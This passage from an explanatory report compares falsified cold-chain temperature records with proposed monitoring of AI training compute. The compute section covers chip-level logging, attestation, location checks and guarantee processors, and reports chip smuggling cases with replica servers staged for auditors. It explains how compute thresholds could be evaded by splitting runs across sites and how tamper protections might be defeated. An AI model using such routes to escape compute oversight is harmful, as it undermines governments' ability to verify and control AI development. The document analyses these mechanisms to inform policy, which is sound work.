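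| China, medicines | Collects, displays, stores and transmits readings live, with alarms in the lorry and at a distance | Audits any carrier it hires, and keeps transport records for at least five years |

The American food rule lets the carrier and the shipper agree on what counts as proof of temperature. Air temperatures taken at loading and unloading can be enough, which leaves the hours in between undocumented. The EU's frozen-food rule has a gap at the end of the journey, because a lorry on local deliveries needs only an easily visible thermometer.

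China also regulates the distributors' computer systems. Under the checklist, staff need approval from the quality department to change business data, and the system must log the reason for each change and generate dates and times itself. The 2023 measures require regulators to inspect distributors of refrigerated medicines at least once a year, which is much more often than the EU minimum for unannounced technical audits of tachograph workshops.

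### Missing records

In late June 2014, Taiwan's consumer protection authorities received a complaint that carriers were ignoring customers' delivery instructions and moving chilled and frozen food in ordinary vehicles. On 13 July, they and police, health and highway officials stopped 15 food lorries from 11 logistics firms in New Taipei. None of the 15 had the required paper temperature record, according to *冷凍冷藏運送車查核結果* (2014), the official notice of the results. Six were also too warm for their cargo, which included fruit, dumplings and fish, and five of those six belonged to the same home-delivery firm. The health department set a deadline for corrections.

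The other nine lorries were cold enough when officials stopped them, so many of the carriers without records may have had nothing to hide. Keeping records takes some effort, and a carrier has little reason to keep them, let alone falsify them, if nobody asks to see them. The same was true in the two EU countries where hardly anybody bought tachograph charts in the 1990s. The missing records involved 11 firms, so the problem clearly went beyond one company.

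In another Taiwanese check, officials looked at 80 vehicles from 35 companies. FrozenFoodsBiz's *Frozen Food Trucks in Taiwan Not Cold Enough, Says CPC* reports that 35 of the 48 frozen-food lorries, or 73%, were not holding −18 °C on their delivery runs, and that some companies lacked proper records. The officials chose the vehicles at random, so this is better evidence than a check that follows a complaint. But the lorries' temperatures don't show whether anyone falsified records. Some lorries may have been warm because their doors were opened for many deliveries. The EU also requires the least recording for local delivery.

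In 2017, China's drug inspectors visited 15 wholesalers licensed to sell biological or refrigerated medicines. Six failed and one was not trading, according to the *2017年度药品检查报告*, the annual report of the drug regulator's inspection centre (CFDI). Common faults included missing temperature records, cold stores that didn't raise an alarm when they got too warm, and deliveries with no temperature data.

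The six failures cover every kind of breach, so they do not show that 40% of these firms had bad temperature records. Fewer wholesalers of narcotic and psychotropic drugs failed (three of 15), but the samples are too small for the difference to mean much. The inspectors also reported that wholesalers in general had improved, with serious defects at 38 of 50 in 2016 and 19 of 55 in 2017. CFDI credits tougher inspections, which may be right, but a different choice of firms could also produce the fall, as with the European tachograph figures.

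### Invented records

The same Chinese report describes the clearest case of fabrication. In 2017 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Hangzhou Puji, which made biological products from pig blood. They found that the company had forged the temperature records of the refrigerated lorries that carried the blood.

Besides forging the transport log, the company had invented test results for its products, air-monitoring data for its clean rooms and production records for batches already on sale, and had changed the clocks on its laboratory computers. CFDI doesn't explain how the forged transport log was discovered. Because the company falsified so much, it seems likely that it was first caught for something else and that the false lorry temperatures were found as a result. If so, a carrier that forges only its temperature logs would be harder to catch.

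China punishes an invented record more severely than a missing one. Its checklist for wholesalers has 256 items, of which 10 are critical and 103 are major. Recording the temperature in transit is a major item, and a wholesaler that fails it but has few other faults gets time to fix the problems. Honesty is a critical item, and a firm could lose its distribution certificate for failing that item alone. China abolished that certificate in 2019, but the 2023 measures keep a similar distinction by letting regulators treat deceptive records as a serious offence.

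This gives a distributor that forgot to switch on its logger a good reason to admit it, but it also encourages a distributor with an accurate record of a warm journey to lose that record. The remedy is to treat a missing record as severely as one that shows a warm journey. The checklist does this explicitly for medicines that customers send back, which the distributor must refuse if they come without temperature data. For ordinary deliveries, the recipient has to confirm that the temperature was right for the whole journey, which ought to have the same result. The missing transit data that inspectors found in 2017 suggests that some recipients accepted deliveries anyway.

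### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A temperature log can be genuine and still mislead, because the probe usually measures the air at one point in the lorry, not the goods. Air warms and cools much faster than a pallet of frozen fish. If the fish was already too warm when it went into a cold lorry, the log will show no problem. If someone opens the doors for a few minutes, the log may show a sharp rise even though the fish has not warmed.

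Several of the Chinese rules deal with this. The lorry has to reach the right temperature before loading starts. Medicines must be stacked at least 10 cm from the front wall of the compartment and 5 cm from the sides, rear and floor, and no higher than the bottom of the cold-air outlet. Without those gaps the air doesn't circulate evenly, and the probe's reading is a poor guide to the temperature in the middle of the load.

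A log can also come from the wrong vehicle. The complaint in Taiwan was partly about frozen food travelling in ordinary vehicles, which even accurate records from the company's refrigerated lorries would not reveal. Tachograph ghosting is similar, because it records one driver's hours under another person's name.

None of the Taiwanese or Chinese findings clearly shows somebody deliberately using an accurate log in this way, and none involves false signals at the probe, the cold-chain equivalent of the sensor-level fraud on lorries. In South Korea, an ordinance under the law in KLRI's *Livestock Products Sanitary Control Act* (2024) sets most of the transport rules for meat, milk and eggs. The law's articles on operators' duties and banned sales don't mention devices that falsify a lorry's temperature, so they are no evidence that Korean carriers use such devices.

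This kind of fraud isn't necessarily rare. An inspector who asks for a record notices at once if there isn't one, but needs a second measurement from the cargo itself to find out that a genuine record doesn't match the cargo.

### A buyer who wants the truth

The haulier and the customer in an ordinary haulage deal have little reason to expose a false tachograph record, because both save money and the other road users at risk have no part in the deal. A supermarket that buys frozen fish has more reason to expose a false temperature record. If the fish thawed on the way, the supermarket has paid for something it can't sell, or may make its customers ill.

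The supermarket can also ask the supplier to pack a separate logger with the fish, measure the fish's temperature on arrival, or send a sample to a laboratory, so it doesn't have to rely on the carrier's recorder. It can also refuse the load. The buyer gets this evidence at its own loading bay, usually within hours of the end of the journey, whereas police and transport inspectors had to work much harder for it.

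In China, a distributor that receives refrigerated medicines must check their temperature on arrival, download and save the temperature record of the journey, and refuse the delivery if the temperature was wrong at any point. The American food rule also requires recipients to assess whether food that needs refrigeration has become dangerously warm, for example by measuring its temperature or smelling it.

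A buyer's refusal of a load can also be a severe penalty, because a carrier that has to pay for a lorryload of medicine may lose many times what it saved on fuel. The buyer's checks also make detection more likely, so both the penalty and the chance of detection in the deterrence condition for tachographs discourage cheating here.

A separate logger records the temperature only where it is placed. If a lorry carries 20 pallets and the four nearest the doors get too warm, one logger on a randomly chosen pallet has a 20% chance of catching the problem, and three loggers on different randomly chosen pallets have a 51% chance. If the refrigeration fails and the whole lorry warms up, a single logger is enough. The buyer's check is therefore much better at catching a carrier that turned off the cooling than one that loaded the lorry badly.

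The carrier also must not be able to tamper with the logger or swap it. This is easier to ensure than with a tachograph, because the logger can travel inside a sealed package and the carrier has it for only one trip.

### When the buyer's check fails

A buyer may not be able to see that a vaccine has overheated, and testing its strength in a laboratory takes time and uses up doses. Spoiled food can also look fine. Lab Manager's *This Sticker Shows Whether Cold-Chain Food Products Have Spoiled* describes a sticker, developed by a Korean research institute, on which an image appears after exposure to room temperature. Since the 1990s, vaccine makers have used a similar label on vials that darkens permanently as it accumulates heat. These labels track the product's exposure to heat instead of the lorry's temperature, so they also address the problem of a genuine log that doesn't reflect the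 cargo. But the vaccine label doesn't react to freezing, which ruins some vaccines.

The damage may also have happened at a stage the buyer's check doesn't cover. In October 2026 the American company Kayem Foods recalled more than 1.5 million pounds of ready-to-eat meat because it might have become too warm in storage, according to Food Safety News' *More than 1.5 million pounds of hot dogs, bacon, sausage, turkey breasts* (2026). The recall notice was not about a false record. But if the meat warmed before it was shipped, even a perfect log of the delivery would not have recorded the problem.

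The buyer's interests change once it accepts the goods. A wholesaler checking a delivery wants to know if it got too warm. If the wholesaler discovers a problem after accepting the delivery, it has to take the loss or pass the goods on. Most medicines and frozen foods change hands several times, so each buyer's check is useful only if the next buyer checks too. The person who finally uses them rarely sees any of the logs.

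Some buyers don't want accurate records. Hangzhou Puji received the pig blood, so it should have checked the carrier's log. Instead it forged the log, presumably because it needed paperwork for the inspectors more than it needed good blood. A buyer that profits from bad goods can be worse than no buyer at all, because an inspector may take its acceptance as evidence that the goods were sound.

In 2016 Chinese authorities disclosed that a former hospital pharmacist in Shandong and her daughter had spent years selling vaccines without proper refrigeration. Police put the trade at about 570 million yuan. The sellers hardly needed convincing temperature records, because their buyers didn't insist on them. The vaccines were cheap, often because they were close to their expiry date, and some reached public vaccination clinics. The children who received them could not have known they had been badly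 stored. The World Health Organization said that badly stored vaccines rarely cause harm themselves, and that the main danger is that they don't protect people.

When buyer and seller both gain, the penalty has to come from outside the deal. South Korea ties one such penalty to the value of the sales, so it matters much more to a large seller than a flat fine would. Under the law, in KLRI's translation, officials can impose a surcharge of up to twice the value of the products sold for serious offences such as selling meat that carries pathogens, and they must consider how much the offender gained.

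### How common is it?

The Taiwanese and Chinese checks don't measure how often records are falsified. They counted lorries without records, lorries that were too warm and wholesalers that broke the rules, but not lorries with false records. Estimating the rate of falsification would require inspectors to compare a sample of records with independent measurements, which none of these checks did.

The lack of court cases is weak evidence that cheating is rare. Tachograph fraud is an offence against the state, so detecting it tends to produce a conviction, which can be counted. A buyer who catches a carrier with a false temperature log can refuse the load, claim on the insurance and find another carrier. None of this appears in public statistics, so public evidence of false records may shrink as buyers get better at catching them. The buyer may even prefer to keep quiet, to avoid telling its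 own customers that some of its food had thawed.

Large shippers of medicines probably hold much of the missing evidence. Those that pack their own loggers could compare the readings with the carriers' records for a random sample of trips. The share of trips where the two differed by more than the position of the probes could explain would be a reasonable first estimate of how often records are falsified. But it would cover only carriers who knew the customer might be checking, and they are likely to be the most honest.

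## What monitoring of AI training has been proposed, and how much of it exists?

An inspector could already visit a data centre, read its electricity meter and find out roughly where some of its chips are. But no monitor on the market can prove to a suspicious government how much computing went into a particular AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

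### Why verify compute?

Anyone with access to a model, its training data or its algorithms can copy or hide them. Compute is easier to check, for three reasons that Ansari takes from earlier research. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can use export controls to keep chips from a buyer. Compute can also be measured in arithmetic operations, so regulators can put a number in a rule. It also helps that few factories make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation.

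The main weakness of a threshold on training compute is that compute is an unreliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Every year, developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically needs less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can pass on much of the large model's ability. A model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting any threshold and eventually add tests of what models can do.

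Thresholds also go out of date quickly. The computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run 20 months from now would use about ten times as much computing as today's largest, and a threshold set at today's level would no longer single it out.

### The arithmetic of a large training run

The time a training run takes depends on three numbers:

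*T = C / (n × r)*

Here *T* is the time in seconds, *C* is the total number of operations, *n* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of operations each chip sustains per second. Suppose 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 per second, so 10^26 operations would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

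The figure of 10^26 operations was the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, which the next president revoked in January 2025. Suppose a developer divides the 10,000 chips equally among four data centres, and each centre truthfully reports its share of the work as 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A regulator could discover that the whole run was over the threshold only by adding the reports together, and to do that it would need to know that they concerned the same model. The two paper charts that split one driver's day present the same problem, because each is accurate but neither shows the day's total.

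A lower threshold helps only up to a point. All four sites would exceed the EU's figure, so the developer would have to use at least ten sites to stay within it. Ansari cites the research organisation RAND's analysis of BLOOM, an openly published language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, the same training could have appeared in the records as 58 unrelated runs of 10^22 operations each.

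One proposed remedy would have each cloud provider keep a running total of the chip-hours each customer uses, and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. This works if a customer uses one provider, but if the customer uses several, somebody has to add up their totals. Distance used to discourage customers from splitting a training run between providers, because the chips in a run exchange data constantly. Start-ups have now trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It's unclear whether the largest models could be trained this way.

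Even a complete record of chips and days shows only the most computation the chips could have done. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At that speed, 10,000 of them would do 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 289 days, two and a half times the figure above. An inspector needs a counter or an account of the work that somebody can check to find out how much the chips did.

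At present regulators have neither. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

### Logs from sampled chips

Yonadav Shavit published one of the first detailed designs in 2023. As Ansari describes it, the check has four steps:

1. Firmware on each chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights, which are the bulk of its parameters.
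2. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the snapshot. It stores the hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips.
4. The developer supplies a transcript of the training run, and the inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether one logged snapshot really leads to the next.

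Inspectors can use a small sample of chips. If a training run used a share *f* of the chips, a random sample of *n* chips has about a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of including at least one of them. For a run on 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance, whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so this method can't find undeclared compute.

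A hash requires no secret key. Inspectors have to trust the firmware that computes it, which in practice means trusting the chipmaker that signs the firmware.

The last step is the difficult one, because repeating the training could reveal the developer's data and methods. Shavit suggested doing it on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could instead show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, but they take far too much computing at this scale. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to later researchers, and Ansari still lists it as needing research and development.

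### Attestation

Nvidia fuses the secret key for attestation into the H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then sign a report that a remote computer can verify.

An inspector learns from the report that a genuine chip of a certain type is running approved firmware. This is useful for an inventory, but it does not show how long the chip has been training a model, or which model.

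Proving more would require a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The developer could run training inside it, and the chip could sign a statement that the total stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that these environments did not yet cover several AI chips working together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A year later, Ansari still called this gap the central limitation, since the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors.

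### Location checks

A location check verifies that a chip is near a particular place. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the exchange takes two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server.

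A slow response may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. It needs servers reasonably near every place where chips are allowed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The inspector sees an area on a map, accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell most countries apart but not two neighbouring data centres. The location also doesn't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another continent.

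### Counting operations inside the chip

The closest equivalent of the tachograph would be a meter that counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has performance counters, so adapting them would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers this option the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

A second design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computing that runs down with use, and stops part of the chip from working unless somebody renews the allowance with a cryptographic licence. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors is enough once designers add protection against physical attack.

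The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore keep its own signed record of the work.

The guarantee processors in different enclosures could also combine their records. In the example with four data centres, they could add up the operations and sign one statement that training the model took less than a certain amount of computing. An inspector would see that statement but not the exact total or anything else about the model. This would solve the problem of separate reports, as long as all the chips in the run had guarantee processors.

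The signing key stays inside an enclosure that can respond to tampering by wiping the key and blowing tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. An inspector would notice a wiped key because the chip could no longer sign anything. The tamper-detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Control of the rules is separate from control of the signing key. The guarantee processor can just report, or its firmware can block work that breaks a rule. Under the proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments voting together could set those rules. The chip might stop working unless its owner installed a firmware update about every three months.

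Enforcement of this kind is politically much harder than monitoring. RAND described a scheme in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. The 289-day training run would then take about 79 years, so whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Ansari expects countries that import their chips to resist this. Petrie and colleagues made the design more flexible than the original concept, which relied on fully automatic checks inside the chip. They thought the original was unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

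They are confident that some version of the FlexHEG can work, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and handle only simpler rules. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. No one has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

### Monitors outside the chip

All the designs so far require inspectors to trust something inside the chip. The alternative is to retrofit an existing data centre with monitors that the inspecting side supplies or controls, so that any keys belong to that side and not to the chipmaker or the operator.

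The simplest monitor is an electricity meter. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. If each chip uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, a run on 10,000 chips draws about 10,000 kW continuously. An inspector can roughly estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but only by assuming how efficiently the chips work. Weather simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no study of how often an inspector relying on power readings would mistake them for AI training.

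Software can do better by combining power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training 95% of the time across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alerts could be false where AI training is rare. If a general-purpose cloud ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them AI training, and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be AI training. The tests also involved operators with nothing to hide, and nobody has systematically measured the accuracy against operators who do have something to hide. Some of the readings came from the chips, so a monitor that relied only on outside equipment would have less data.

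Records that cloud providers already keep for billing can fill some of the gaps. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, but the providers write them themselves, and they don't cover companies that train models on their own chips. Inspectors can also visit declared sites to count the chips and compare the total with the declared number. Infrared images from above can reveal the heat of a large data centre that nobody has reported.

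All this gives an inspector partial measurements that ought to agree. The inspector would still need something like Shavit's transcript and neutral cluster to check what the chips were computing.

### How close are these designs to use?

Ansari placed the mechanisms on a four-point scale, and some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one:

| Rating, April 2026 | What it means | Examples |
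|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Billing records, electricity metering, on-site inspection, software that recognises training if the operator cooperates |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, registers of chips, attestation as cloud companies already use it |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation counters on the chip, proof from training transcripts, guarantee processors, attestation that withstands a hostile government |
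| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed with their keys |

Most of the methods that are ready suit a regulator that can compel companies in its own country to hand over records. Governments that distrust each other would need on-chip counters, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware, all of which still need research. The main exception is on-site inspection, which is ready now and has the strongest record in existing treaties, but it takes a lot of staff and doesn't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of AI audit, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

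The ratings come from a review of work published up to early 2026, not from tests of devices, so a company with an unpublished prototype could be further ahead. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The pattern is probably right, since Petrie and colleagues, who want their design built, also describe years of work.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, work that began in April 2026 would make monitoring widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Europe's changeover to digital tachographs took 14 years, though chips become obsolete much sooner than lorries.

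The delay matters because governments can require a feature in every advanced chip only while a few companies make them all. Experts disagree about how long that will last. One assessment that Ansari quotes says China is "years if not decades away" from making its own advanced chips, while another finds that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

### Does the device have to be unbreakable?

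Ansari argues that it doesn't, and that tamper evidence is the right standard. The argument starts from who is cheating:

- A company that wants to avoid a licence fee or a reporting duty would mostly look for weaknesses in the software. Signed firmware and similar protections, which the best chips already have in some form, can in principle deal with this.
- A well-funded private group might also attack some of its chips physically.
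- A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractically expensive. The greater danger is that it interferes with the design or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

The protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and private groups, but against a government it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of finding out.

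Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard. Their proposed enclosure has to withstand even a highly motivated state, because it replaces a neutral inspector whom all the major powers would trust, and they doubt that such an inspector can be found. They would make the whole design open source so that every government could examine it for hidden weaknesses. RAND's researchers, whom Ansari also cites, are more cautious about both standards. They say that the H100's current features don't protect it from physical attack, and that more research is needed before such devices can be secure in an adversary's hands.

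Tamper evidence is the more realistic goal for the next few years, but it depends on inspectors entering the building and examining the chips. They would also have to distinguish tampering from ordinary failures. If 2% of chips failed in an ordinary year, a site with 10,000 would have 200 dead chips, and one that wiped its key after interference might look much like the rest. Interference at the factory would be even harder to notice, because the chips would ship looking normal and with their seals intact.

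### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, already offers software that can report where its chips are. The company originally described the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to watch for faults, overheating and wasted power. Nvidia says a small program on each server sends readings to its cloud, and its attestation service checks the chips' signed reports against a list of approved firmware. Nvidia therefore both makes the chips and judges whether they are genuine and unaltered.

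On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers will have to use it to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the products are still there.

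The announcement gave no starting date and no list of the chips it covers, as Voltgrid News pointed out. It also didn't specify what would happen to a company that refused. The tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 can also produce signed reports, so the restriction presumably comes from the tool, not the chips.

Fleet Intelligence does monitor the location of chips, but it wouldn't show a regulator how much computing went into a model. At the speed in the earlier example, 100,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in 29 days. The software also measures how busy each chip is, which might be a starting point for estimating training compute. But Nvidia offers those readings to the operator for running the data centre, and has promised American auditors only the identity and location of the chips.

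### The law in December 2026

Apart from the EU's threshold for training compute, the laws and bills relevant to chip monitoring mostly concern where chips are and who may use them.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced AI chips. It was not law as of 4 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that he had not signalled support before.

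Chipmakers and the bill's sponsors have disagreed about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his claim. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that at least some tracking is feasible.

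The bill may not require tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the customer's site, and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. Hauliers likewise know when their workshop inspection is coming.

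Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If the final text keeps that wording, it will favour software location checks and site visits over anything that still needs research, such as a guarantee processor.

Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required overseas data centres to have a licence to supply more than 12 million "points" of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If the points work as they do in earlier export rules, the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. To apply the rule, a data centre has to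 know who its customers are and how much computing capacity it supplies to each, but the limit doesn't depend on what they train.

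## How have existing controls on AI chips been evaded?

In the best-documented cases, smugglers allegedly bought AI chips through a company in a country that could lawfully receive them, then sent them on to China. With no monitor to defeat, they needed only false paperwork and, in one case, replica servers to show auditors after the real ones had gone.

The United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that officials enforce this rule mainly at the point of sale and first shipment, and rely almost entirely on buyers' declarations of where the chips will be used. The controls put nothing on the chip comparable to a tachograph, which stays on the lorry and keeps recording.

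### The Supermicro-linked case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

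The fullest official account is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which describes allegations. Prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They say false documents named Company-1 as the end user, much as ghosting put one driver's hours under another's name. At least $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones.

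Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that headlines often give as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of servers reached China, but they give a figure only for those few weeks in 2025, $510 million. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 10,000 chips, as many as in the earlier example of a training run that passes the EU's threshold in a month.

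Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American authorities had not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives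 subpoena* (2026).

Reports conflict on whether Chang has appeared in court. Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that he had not appeared in court. The later report fits better with the Justice Department's description of him as a fugitive.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened. It doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did, and no court has yet tested the case against them.

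### Which checks raised suspicion, and which failed

Supermicro's own compliance team was suspicious early. In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Company-1 accounted for nearly $100 million of the manufacturer's revenue, a rapid increase. Bloomberg's account of the indictment, with details from AsiaOne, gives this sequence:

| Date | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro's compliance team | The growth in sales prompted an audit and a temporary pause in shipments |
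| April 2025 | Supermicro's compliance team | The team paused shipments again, but soon lifted the hold |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's auditors | The defendants allegedly staged replicas for the audit |
| Several days later | US Commerce Department | It asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, which was still in effect in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | US Commerce Department | Sun allegedly helped stage replicas and made false statements to the inspecting officer |

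Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, quotes a defence lawyer, David Rybicki, who thought the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems a little unfair, because the compliance team paused shipments twice and ordered a further review before the government asked for a hold. It had grounds for suspicion but couldn't make the pauses last.

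Part of the reason may be that Liaw sat on the board and Company-1 was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

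In *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, Scannell reports an allegation that one auditor did not visit the site for the August 2025 audit. The auditor was allegedly enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and received photos and videos of the staged servers instead.

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, described the company as a victim. In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) said the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as its own compliance team. It's less clear that the scheme deceived the authorities, because the Commerce Department had asked for the hold about four months before its officer visited the warehouse and so probably had doubts already. But by then Company-1 had bought most or all of the servers, and the hold could not bring back any that were in China.

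Company-wide reviews also missed the alleged smuggling. In 2024, while it was going on, a board committee examined 11 export transactions that Supermicro's former auditor, EY, had noted, and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around the controls. Deep Quarry points out that EY's concerns were about shipments to Russia, so the committee was checking a sample chosen for a different problem.

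A later board inquiry into the transactions in the indictment found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The company disciplined or dismissed several employees for breaking its policies. It still faces inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

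The replicas would not have fooled an auditor who switched one on. If most of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, testing two or three at random is very likely to expose them. A location check would also help, because a replica has no key to sign a reply. But Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, and a genuine server that is switched off doesn't reply either. So inspectors who rely on location checks will still need to visit warehouses and switch on a sample of the servers they find.

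### Other prosecutions, and how many chips get through

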